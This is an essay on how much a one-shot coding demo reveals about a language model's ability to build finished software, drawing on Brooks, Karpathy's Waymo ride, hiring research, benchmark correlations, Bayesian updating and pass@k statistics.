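# What a one-shot demo shows about an AI model's ability to build finished software

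## What a one-shot demo is and what a finished product needs

A one-shot demo is software that a coding model (a language model used to write or change software) produces from a single request, without later correction, and that someone shows to others as evidence of what the model can do. It is usually a small game, simulation or web app. These demos spread easily because people don't need expertise to watch them. Many viewers infer that the model could also build a finished product, which is software that meets its full requirements, keeps working in real use, can be changed safely and is fit for others to depend on. A given model may or may not be able to do that, but whether the demo supports the inference depends first on how much of a finished product it shows.

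### A task board from one sentence

*WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for web applications that models generate, includes this request among its examples: "Create a kanban board similar to Trello, but simpler." A kanban board is a task board, with columns such as "to do" and "done" and a card for each task; Trello is a well-known commercial one. Suppose a model returns a working page. The person who typed the request adds a few cards, drags one to "done", renames another and posts a recording. All of this lies on the happy path, the sequence of actions a user takes when nothing unusual happens. The recording leaves a good deal open:

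- what the board does with an empty title, or with a title ten thousand characters long
- what happens when two people move the same card at the same moment
- whether the cards are still there, and intact, after the server restarts
- whether one customer can read or delete another customer's cards
- whether a developer can add due dates next month without breaking the dragging
- whether the board keeps running for weeks, and who notices when it stops

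Some of these may not matter for the board in question. *WebCoderBench* grades its requests by complexity, from simple single-page apps that manage one kind of item to platforms with many customers, real-time collaboration and fine-grained access control. A private to-do board is near the bottom of that scale and Trello is much nearer the top, yet the two can look the same in a thirty-second demo. The request doesn't specify which one the user wanted. It is the whole specification (the statement of what the software must do) and covers none of the items above, so a model that leaves out access control has still done what was asked.

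These omissions are still serious. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reproduces the 2025 top ten web application security risks. The first is broken access control, which means that the checks on who may do what are missing or that users can get around them. Someone who demonstrates a board alone, from one account, cannot run into this fault. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), a report on a web service for workplace learning, describes a user who could not get back to a usable login form after their session expired, even though their account was still valid. A demo that begins with a fresh login misses this kind of fault. According to the report, its own production checks support a "bounded demonstration" and do not establish availability, capacity for simultaneous users or recovery from infrastructure failures.

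*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) measured what happens to data after a restart. It gave ten models 24 everyday backend jobs (the server-side work of storing records, sending emails and so on), each in a single prompt. It then crashed every working solution just before each of its writes and ran it again, as an operator would after a crash. In one job, a refund, the generated code credits the customer and then marks the order as refunded, so a crash between the two steps can lead to a second refund on the re-run. Whether it does depends on the database mode, which the code never mentions. In Python's default mode, the library groups the writes, and a crash discards the unfinished group. In the other common mode, autocommit, the database saves each write at once, so the first credit survives the crash and the re-run adds another.

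With the plain prompt, 85% of the solutions worked when nothing went wrong. Of those, 39% left data half-updated after some crash, even in the forgiving default mode. Of the database code that survived every crash in default mode, 54% failed in autocommit mode. Mahmud and colleagues warn that the absolute rates depend on the tasks they chose. The comparison between the two modes is more reliable because they evaluated the same code in both.

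But they also found that when the prompt asked for crash safety by name, the unsafe share of working code in default mode fell from 26% to 6% for the four models they reached through online services. Those models were mostly larger and newer than the six they ran themselves. When given unsafe code and told the requirement, the four models repaired 85 to 98% of it on the first attempt. Viewers can therefore underestimate a model from a demo as well as overestimate it, because a property missing from one-shot code is poor evidence that the model could not have supplied it.

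A coding agent is a coding model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, run programs and react to the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and instructions. A one-shot demo can come from a bare model or from an agent that works for hours, because "one-shot" means only that the person made a single request. Building the task board is a zero-to-one task, which means making a first working version from an empty folder. Adding due dates next month is a different job, because the change could break something that already works, which programmers call a regression.

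### Brooks's garage programmers

People mistook small programs for products long before language models existed. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) about why such projects run late and over budget. He begins with newspaper stories about two programmers in a remodeled garage whose program surpasses the best efforts of large teams. Brooks writes that every programmer is ready to believe these stories, and he asks why industry has not replaced its teams with such pairs.

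His answer is that the duo and the team make different things. The garage produces a *program*, complete in itself and ready for its author to run on the machine where the author developed it. Work can add value to it in two directions. It becomes a *programming product* when anybody can run, test, repair and extend it, which requires more general code, a large bank of test cases that probe the limits of the input, and thorough documentation. It becomes part of a *programming system* when it works together with other programs. For that it must conform to precisely defined interfaces, keep within a budget of memory and computer time, and pass tests in combination with the other components, and the number of combinations grows very fast. Brooks put a price on each direction:

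| | Stands alone | Works within a larger system |
|---|---|---|
| **For its author's use** | Program: cost 1 | Programming system component: at least 3 |
| **For anyone's use** | Programming product: at least 3 | Programming systems product: 9 |

The factor of nine comes from multiplying three by three. This is valid only if the two kinds of cost do not overlap, and Brooks calls them "essentially independent of each other" in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a chapter of a later edition. He presented the factors as estimates, the first explicitly "as a rule of thumb", and reported no measurements to support them.

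Brooks's factor of nine may not carry over to AI. He started from a *debugged* program, and a one-shot demo may not even be that, so the distance from a demo to a finished product could be longer. But his factors estimate human labour in 1975. Test cases and documentation made up much of the extra work, and coding models produce both quickly, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio today. His list of the extra work has held up better. It includes the work after release. In the later chapter, he puts the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50%, and concludes that programmers must rerun every earlier test after each fix.

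### Karpathy's ride in a Waymo

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving development at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, first misjudged the distance between a demo and a product as a spectator. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that some kinds of work have "a very large demo-to-product gap", meaning that the demo is very easy and the product very hard. The term covers the work and ability still needed to turn the demo into a product.

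Karpathy's example was a ride around Palo Alto with a friend who worked on what is now Waymo, Google's self-driving project. The car drove perfectly, and he came away thinking that self-driving was imminent. He placed the ride in "2014 or something like that", but a few months earlier, in his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he had dated it to 2013 and said it lasted about thirty minutes, on highways and streets, with no human intervention.

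*Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (The Michigan Engineer, 2025) describes the stages that followed. Waymo gave a member of the public a fully autonomous ride on public streets in 2015, ran cars with nobody behind the wheel around Phoenix in 2017, and opened a paid service there in 2020. So six or seven years passed between the perfect ride and the first paying passenger. By mid-2025 the company was giving more than 250,000 rides a week. Karpathy still called the deployments "pretty minimal" that October, but that description is now out of date. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports service in 14 cities, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Hubbard also finds that nearly half of the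 miles carry no passenger, which a single ride could not have shown.

Polish was only part of the work in those years. On the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in 2026, John Collison asked Dolgov whether Waymo could have had a successful service in 2015 with today's knowledge. Dolgov said no, because later breakthroughs, above all in AI, had been critical. He also described a present-day version of the perfect ride. An engineer can take an off-the-shelf model that handles images and text, retrain it to output driving paths, and get a car that drives well in the normal case. Dolgov said that car is still "orders of magnitude away" from what full autonomy requires.

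Karpathy said the gap between a demo and a product is especially large where failure can do serious harm. He thinks this applies to production software, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He exempts much "vibe coding", his name for casual programming in which a person describes what they want and lets the model write the code. If somebody makes a task board for their own weekend plans, the demo may already be good enough.

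Some of the gap between a demo and a finished product appears as soon as strangers can sign up and pay, even when failure would hurt nobody. Karpathy's vibe-coded app MenuGen, for example, turns a photograph of a menu into pictures of the dishes. He had a demo running on his laptop within a few hours. Adding login, payments, a domain name and deployment took another week, most of which he spent clicking through settings in a browser.

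Patel raised two doubts about applying the self-driving story to software: much of the decade spent on self-driving went into robust perception and common sense, which language models now provide, and another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy was not persuaded by the first but granted the second. The Waymo story therefore illustrates how a flawless demonstration can still leave years of work, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many years software will need. The interview's title could lead readers to a similar mistake. As Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the "agent" that Karpathy said was a decade away meant something like an employee. Coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived.

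Karpathy calls the remaining work a "march of nines", meaning an increase in reliability. One of his slides, in the newsletter Latent Space's recap, represents a demo as the code works.any(), which is true if at least one case works, whereas a product needs every case to work.

### The argument, premise by premise

Brooks and Karpathy explain why a demo falls short of a product. Neither point is special to AI, because a human programmer's demo falls short in the same way. The argument that a demo reveals particularly little about a *model* needs further premises:

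1. A demo shows one behaviour on one request.
2. A finished product needs many further properties, and the demo exercises few of them.
3. In human programmers, the ability to make the demo tends to come with the abilities behind those properties.
4. In coding models that link is weaker.
5. The demos people see are a selection, because those who post them tend to choose the ones that came out well.
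6. So a demo should move an estimate of a model's product-building ability only a little.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. A sensible employer could accept both and still learn a lot from a candidate's demo, because people who can build a good demo usually have the related skills too. The argument therefore depends on the claim that this is not true of models, or is less true of them. Evidence that the models with the best task boards also reliably get access control, crash safety and later changes right would remove most of the argument. The crash tests give some support to each side. Working code was often not crash-safe, but the share of working solutions that passed every crash test in both modes ranged from 2% for one small coding model to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5.

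Showing only successful attempts would also weaken the evidence, even if models resembled people exactly, and it can happen without dishonesty. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), a study of how generated programs behave as they run, the researchers discarded any program that failed validation and generated a new one from scratch. That is a reasonable way to get working programs to study. But if someone does the same before posting a demo and doesn't mention the discarded attempts, viewers will overestimate how often the model succeeds.

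The conclusion is easy to overstate. It concerns only how much a demo should change our beliefs about what a model can build. A demo does show that the model, in some harness, has completed this sort of zero-to-one task at least once, which is news when earlier models could not. And although a demo is weak evidence that models can build products, that doesn't make it evidence that they can't. A person can accept all six statements and still believe that models build products now, because of systems that models have already delivered.

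## Why the same demo says more about a human programmer than about a model

Suppose an employer asks a job applicant and a coding model for the same small 3D game, in which the player steers a spaceship through asteroids. Each produces it in one sitting, and the two games are equally good. Most employers would conclude much more about the applicant than about the model. They would be right if the abilities behind a demo and a finished product tend to go together in people (premise 3) and less so in models (premise 4). Both premises are about skill profiles, meaning patterns of strengths and weaknesses across tasks, including which abilities tend to occur together.

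### What the employer fills in

The employer infers years of practice from the applicant's game, because hardly anyone writes a working 3D game as a first program. Those years must have included a lot of debugging, since people's code seldom works the first time. The applicant could probably also list what the game lacks, such as saved games and support for older graphics cards, which they left out because they had only one afternoon. Someone who learned all this can presumably learn the company's code in their first few months on the job.

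The game itself shows none of these things. The employer's inference rests on how people acquire skill, which is slowly, and mostly by building things that break. A person has almost no way of becoming able to write the game in an afternoon that doesn't also teach much of the rest. (Copying a tutorial line by line is the obvious exception, and a good interviewer guards against it by asking the applicant to change something.)

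A model learns to write the game differently than a person does. Karpathy told Patel that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, a process that has little in common with the one that produced brains. He expects it to produce a different kind of intelligence. A model trained this way has processed far more finished code than any person could read, so it can learn to write a game without ever having to keep one working for a year. It may have learned the other abilities too, but the game is no evidence that it needed them.

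Some of what an employer infers about a programmer from a demo also holds for models. A coding agent runs and debugs its program, and many models will give a sensible list of what the program lacks when asked. Models differ more clearly from programmers in learning on the job. Karpathy complained in October 2025 that you could not tell a model something and rely on it to remember. A harness can save notes for the next session, but notes are a poor substitute for the skill a new employee builds up.

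Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come close to running this thought experiment. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, describes a take-home test that the company has used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates get a few hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip. About 1,000 people took the original version, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. The top scorer in an early batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the strongest engineers came straight from university with little evidence of their ability besides their test result.

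Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit, so Hume redesigned the test and cut the limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score on the new version, set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. Scores this high had helped Anthropic find people who could do the whole job. Yet the company's engineers still had plenty of work when Hume wrote in January 2026, mainly difficult debugging, systems design and working out how to verify correctness.

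This evidence is informal. Anthropic could check how well the test predicted job performance only for the people it hired, and Hume did not test a model in an engineer's job. The division of labour he described may also have changed since. But it is a real case in which the same test score justified different conclusions about a person and a model.

### Performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the mistake of judging an AI system's competence from its performance as we would a person's. Performance is what a person or system did on one occasion, and competence is the general ability an observer infers from it. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also explain how to pay on the bus. If someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee,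 we assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a baby can play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce that Frisbee caption but could not answer such questions. Brooks concluded that "human-style generalizations do not apply" to AI.

Rodney Brooks's Frisbee example is outdated, since language models now answer all his questions about it, but he has applied the same argument to newer systems. Writing about GPT-3 and GPT-4, he held that a program's competence may be narrow "in a way that would never happen with a person". The first of his laws in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that people who watch an AI system perform a task usually overestimate its competence in related areas. The same piece claims that language models cannot reason at all, which has not held up. For example, when Hume drafted a replacement test about rearranging data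 on a chip, Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could rearrange the whole computation instead, an optimisation Hume had not thought of. Brooks's warning about generalising still holds without the claim about reasoning, but his record also shows the need for care in assuming that a system that is narrow one year will still be narrow a few years later.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar point to exams in 2023, after OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they objected that the model might have memorised test material. On a programming contest site, it had solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Their deeper objection, which would apply even if the questions were new, was that bar exams overemphasise subject knowledge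 and underemphasise practical skill, which is hard to test in a standard way. This is tolerable for people, who mostly acquire some of both on the way to the exam, but it favours a language model, which is strongest at subject knowledge.

The findings about GPT-4 are dated, and the objection to exams applies less strongly to demos, because a game is at least a piece of software, while lawyers don't answer exam questions as part of their work. The parallel still holds for the parts of each job that the exam and the demo leave out.

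*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this line of thought into a definition. An interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, is any rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and one interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, including their mistakes, and *M* is the corresponding set for models. A "keystone" is a small set of questions chosen so that the only interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them is *c* itself. A person who passes the keystone has therefore understood the concept. This guarantee covers only *H*. If *M* contains errors that no person makes, a model can pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong, which the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

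"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. When judging whether an example was valid, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale counts pure guessing as 100%. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

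The human half of this comparison is weaker. The framework defines a keystone as a test that a person can pass only if they can use the concept, and then treats giving a correct definition as a keystone. But many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot an example of it. The framework is still useful for stating premise 4 precisely. The spaceship game would be a keystone for programming if everyone who could write it could also do the rest of the job. Even if that were true, it would establish nothing about models until someone had checked that models fail in the same patterns as people.

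Observers do seem to carry their expectations over to models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed survey respondents how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate for another. They used 18,972 such judgements to build a statistical model of people's expectations, and compared it with the answers of eight language models. The expectations fitted GPT-4 best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst for a user who demands 99%, because its correct answers made people too confident about the rest. The differences at the 99% threshold were small, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the weakest model on a scale from zero to one. All eight models are now obsolete, but the kind of error is still recognisable. Respondents who saw Llama-2 keep track of players swapping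 positions in a football match expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it failed to do.

All this concerns successes that lead people to expect too much. The psychologist Chaz Firestone is more interested in failures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) takes its two terms from linguistics, where competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does with that knowledge under practical limits. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsiness hid what they knew. Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which remove or equalise such limits before anyone concludes that an ability is missing.

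A poor demo is also weak evidence of what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 at first gave up on Hume's test at a limit it thought it couldn't beat, as most human candidates did. Hume then told it what speed was achievable, without saying how, and it found the trick. Anyone who judged it when it first gave up would have underestimated it. The opening thought experiment can also favor the human applicant, because "one sitting" gives them an afternoon and the chance to play the game while building it. A bare model can't play the game, and an agent can only if its harness lets it run the game and look at the screen.

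### How well a sample of work predicts the job

Personnel psychologists have spent decades measuring something close to Premise 3. In a work sample test, candidates perform a piece of the job under standard conditions. Researchers then correlate the scores with job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For many years the standard correlation was 0.54, where 0 means the test has no predictive value and 1 means it predicts perfectly. That figure came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which ranked work samples above every other method it listed.

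Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) lowered that estimate to 0.33 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They mainly objected to a statistical correction in the older literature. If an employer hires only high scorers, its staff's scores vary little, which hides part of the relation between score and performance. Analysts therefore adjusted their correlations upwards. But most studies tested existing staff whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, so a large adjustment was a mistake.

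For work samples, Sackett and colleagues also replaced an old narrative review with a newer analysis of 54 studies, 53 of which tested current employees. The average raw correlation was 0.26. Allowing for the unreliability of performance measures raised it to 0.33, and they added no correction for narrow range. Some other results from the same revision give a sense of scale:

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues |
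|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.33 means that differences in test scores account for about 11% of the differences in job performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the candidate with the better work sample in a randomly chosen pair will be the better employee about 61% of the time, compared with 68% under the older estimate and 50% for a coin toss. The correlation also varies between settings and should fall below 0.21 in roughly one in ten. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by the same group, urges employers to consider that variation as well as the average.

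These numbers cover many occupations, and programming may be harder to assess than most. The Shape of Code blog post *Comparing developer/LLM coding performance* contends that nobody has an effective measure of developer performance. A game that an applicant chose to show is also a less controlled test than a standard task with a scoring guide. And the first thing the employer inferred from the game was years of experience, which predict very little about how well someone does the job.

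Premise 3 holds in a modest form. Nearly everyone in the 54 studies already had the job, so the correlations measure how well a work sample sorts people who can all do the work to some standard. They do not measure how well it separates programmers from people who cannot program, and a working 3D game is presumably much better evidence of that difference. An employer who sees the game can be fairly sure that the applicant is a programmer, but much less sure that the applicant is a good one. The first conclusion relies on long experience with people, and we do not yet have comparable experience with a new model.

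### Do models have a general ability?

The models' test results are a serious problem for Premise 4. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If their abilities were odd and unrelated, a model that did well on one benchmark would often do badly on another.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks under study. The benchmarks ranged from scientific questions to command-line work and tasks modelled on paid professional jobs. Every pair correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain such a pattern, attributed 74.5% of the shared variation to one general factor. Zhu also predicted scores on each of the four benchmarks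 closest to paid work from a plain average of the other eleven, and that average accounted for 77% of the differences between models.

Other researchers find much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across 156 models to one factor, although its data come from the same leaderboard operator. Kearns reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests for older models.

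An average of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for human work samples, seems to reverse premises 3 and 4. It would mean that models have more uniform skills than human programmers and that their demos are the better guide.

But the two figures are not comparable, because the human studies compare people who already hold similar jobs, while a leaderboard includes weak and strong models from different periods. A wider spread of ability produces higher correlations. In Zhu's data, a model's release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Developers improve many things between one model and the next, so abilities can rise together even if improving one does not improve the other. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the general factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which is still large. The size of that drop is very uncertain because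 the data cover only 96 configurations.

Models can also be specialists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that one capability number predicts most scores well, but it also cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Claude models at the time were often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Weak vision matters when building a 3D game, because the builder has to notice when something looks wrong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of short coding problems and a test of difficult general knowledge, but its method allowed correlations from as few as five models, so this figure is weak evidence.

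A more important limit is what the benchmarks contain. In 2025, Alex Gu of MIT, who led a review of AI for software engineering, told Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that most coding benchmarks use small, self-contained programs written from scratch and rarely include testing or maintenance. Some newer benchmarks set longer tasks, but Zhu still leaves open whether the leaderboard's scores predict performance on real professional work. Since these tests mostly stop short of a finished product, a strong correlation among them cannot show how demos relate to finished products.

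Even so, the general factor rules out the crudest version of premise 4, in which a model's abilities are unrelated to each other. If one model's demos are consistently better than another's, that model is probably also better at the work the demos don't show.

### Rank and level

Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a product usually needs to know both which model is best and how often it succeeds. A correlation cannot show the success rate. The following invented table gives the share of small demos that four models get right and the share of finished products they would deliver in two imaginary worlds.

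| Model | Working demos | Finished products, world 1 | Finished products, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 1% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 4% |
| C | 85% | 75% | 6% |
| D | 95% | 85% | 8% |

In both worlds, the models rank in the same order and the correlation between demos and products is 1. But a buyer who uses model D after seeing the same impressive demos gets a finished product most of the time in world 1 and fails eleven times out of twelve in world 2.

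In world 1 the product rate is the demo rate minus 10 points, and in world 2 it is one fifth of the demo rate minus 11 points. Both have the form *product = a + b × demo*, and a correlation is the same for any *a* and any positive *b*. Analysts of benchmarks usually discard *a* and *b* at the start. Zhu, for example, rescales every benchmark to an average of zero and the same spread, which is sensible when one test gives percentages and another gives chess-style ratings. After that step, all three columns of the table become identical.

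Zhu cites a price index built on benchmark scores as a case where this matters with real data. When its author removed tests whose questions might have leaked into training data, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

To find *a* and *b*, somebody has to measure finished products. Employers have in effect done this for people by hiring many programmers and seeing how they turned out, so they have a rough sense of what an applicant's game shows about the applicant's level. Judging a model's demo the same way means using the human values of *a* and *b*, which may be about right, too generous or too harsh, and the demo cannot show which. Values measured on last year's models are a better starting point, but new training can change them. Real models also don't fall on a neat line as the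 invented ones do, since some that score alike on first versions differ widely on complete programs. When the link is this uncertain, we need probability to work out how far one success should move an estimate.

### How premise 4 could become false

The weak link need not be permanent. Firestone describes a case in which different training produced an ability that had been missing. Most image classifiers of the late 2010s labelled a cat with the texture of elephant skin "elephant", where people answer "cat". Many researchers took this for a deep difference between human and machine vision. Geirhos and colleagues then built a training set in which shape stayed constant within each category but texture did not. Networks trained on it classified by shape. They had been capable of this before, but their earlier training had not required it.

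Training a network on a task that requires an ability does not always give it that ability. Firestone also reports that Kim and colleagues trained nine similar networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which is easy for people, and all nine stayed at or near chance.

Coding models look more like the first case. The crash tests by Mahmud and colleagues showed that a model given a plain prompt may not use an ability it already has. A developer could design training that requires the ability every time. For example, the developer could request a task board in one sentence, then restart the server halfway through a write, log in as a second customer, and later ask for due dates. A model rewarded only for passing all of these checks would have arrived at a good-looking board in a way more like the applicant's, so its demos would be better evidence.

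Whether that has happened is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. Testing it would require a group of models released at about the same time, one-sentence requests that nobody had tuned them for, and held-out tests, which are checks the models did not see while building. If nearly every board that worked on screen also passed those tests, premise 4 would be false for those models, even if it had been true of earlier ones.

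## How much a single success can prove

An employer who sees the spaceship game should think better of both the applicant and the model. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising an estimate given new evidence, gives the size of the change. The calculation requires an estimate of how likely the builder was to be capable before the game was seen, how often capable builders produce such a game, and how often incapable ones do. "Capable" here means able to finish products. Ability comes in degrees, but treating it as yes-or-no keeps the arithmetic simple.

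### One game, two builders

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants, or 20%, are capable. A capable applicant makes the game 95% of the time, so 190 of the 200 succeed. An incapable applicant succeeds 10% of the time, so 80 of the other 800 also succeed. Of the 270 applicants with a working game, 190 are capable, so seeing a working game raises the employer's estimate that the applicant is capable from 20% to about 70%.

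Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are capable and succeed 95% of the time, but that incapable models now make the game 60% of the time because the request is a familiar one. Capable models produce 190 working games and incapable ones produce 480. About 28% of the 670 working games therefore come from capable models, so seeing one raises the estimated chance that a model is capable by only eight points, from 20%.

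The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. It is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 for the applicant and 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, for the model. To update the starting estimate, we convert it to odds (20% is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability. For the applicant, the new odds are 0.25 × 9.5 = 2.375, and the probability is 2.375 / 3.375, or about 70%. For the model, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.58 = 0.395, and the probability is 0.395 / 1.395, or about 28%.

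The answer depends heavily on the invented 60%:

| How often an incapable builder makes the demo (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after one demo, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 21% |

A more beautiful game is better evidence only if incapable builders are less likely to produce it, because this calculation does not otherwise account for how the game looks.

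More demos can provide stronger evidence. With the ratio of 1.6, five demos multiply the odds by about 10, roughly as much as one demo did for the applicant. This requires the five successes to be independent once we know whether the model is capable. Five space games would not meet that condition, because whatever allowed an incapable model to make the first would help it make the rest.

The ratio also doesn't determine the starting estimate. Someone who already gives the model a 60% chance, because of systems it has delivered, ends at 70% after the same weak demo.

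### The best of ten tries

A posted demo may be the best of several tries. Suppose a model produces a working game from a given prompt one time in five, and a person runs the prompt ten times and posts the best result. The chance that all ten tries fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, so the person will have a working game to post about 89% of the time. Viewers who see only that game may well assume it is typical.

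The same selection would greatly weaken the evidence about the human applicant. If an incapable person who succeeds 10% of the time gets ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 65%. A capable person is almost certain to succeed at least once. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9.5 to about 1.5, and the estimate after the demo falls from 70% to 28%, the same as the estimate for the model after a single try. With ten tries, a capable model and an incapable one will both almost certainly produce the game, so the estimate for the model stays at 20%. A viewer who doesn't know how many tries the model had should choose an estimate between 20% and 28%.

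A model's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports a task on which one model scored 0.000 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software started from an identical state each time. Someone who saw only one of those runs could have judged the model hopeless or quite good, depending on which run it was.

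Choosing among models has a similar effect. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes three models that tied on a benchmark of demanding changes to open-source projects. Each model solved 33 of the 95 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. Someone who gave every task to all three models and showed only the best result could therefore show a success on 58% of the tasks, although each model alone solved about 35%.

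Selection continues after the poster has finished. If 1,000 people each try a request once, and the model succeeds 1% of the time, about ten of them will get a working game. Suppose those ten post it and the others don't bother. Every poster can then say truthfully that it worked the first time. Asking each of them how many tries they made won't expose the problem, because the number that matters is the tries made by everyone. Their followers then share the most impressive of the ten. (People who enjoy laughing at AI apply the same filter in reverse, and their collections of failures are no better as evidence.)

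*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in a web application, three times each. The model completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs and 58 of 63 attempts (92%) in the official run. The paper published the official figure, although it was lower, and mentioned that the model "got unlucky".

### At least once or every time

Benchmark designers use two measures to distinguish succeeding at least once from succeeding every time. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so a demo picked from ten tries is a pass@10 result. *Pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k is *p*^k. The two are equal for a single attempt, but as *k* increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

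In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested agents on writing code that engineers use to calculate how structures bend and deform. They ran each of 17 tasks five times and compared the output with reference solutions. Claude Opus 5, in a simple harness that let it run and revise its code, scored 96.5% on pass@3 (at least one of three attempts succeeds) and 77.1% on pass^3 (all three succeed).

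Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, can be far higher than pass^3, the chance that all three succeed. Both can be estimated from five runs by looking at every possible group of three. Suppose three of the five runs succeed, a plain success rate of 60%. Five runs contain ten different groups of three. Every group includes at least one success, because only two runs failed, so the pass@3 estimate is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so the pass^3 estimate is 10%.

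The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. A model with an even chance on every task has the same average, but scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3. Newer models lie between these extremes. On everyday agent tasks, *ShellBench* (2026) reports a single-attempt rate of 63.0% and a pass^3 of 44.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^3 would have been only about 25%, so many of its failures must be concentrated on particular tasks. This helps users whose task is one the model handles reliably, but a demo of a different task won't show whether theirs is.

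Games are a favourite subject for demos, and the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is wide there. In *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a set of repairs to running software, GPT-6 Astra repaired 62.1% of the game tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 34.5% in all three. For web applications, the figures were 75.0% and 61.1%. There were only 29 game tasks, so the percentages for games are rough.

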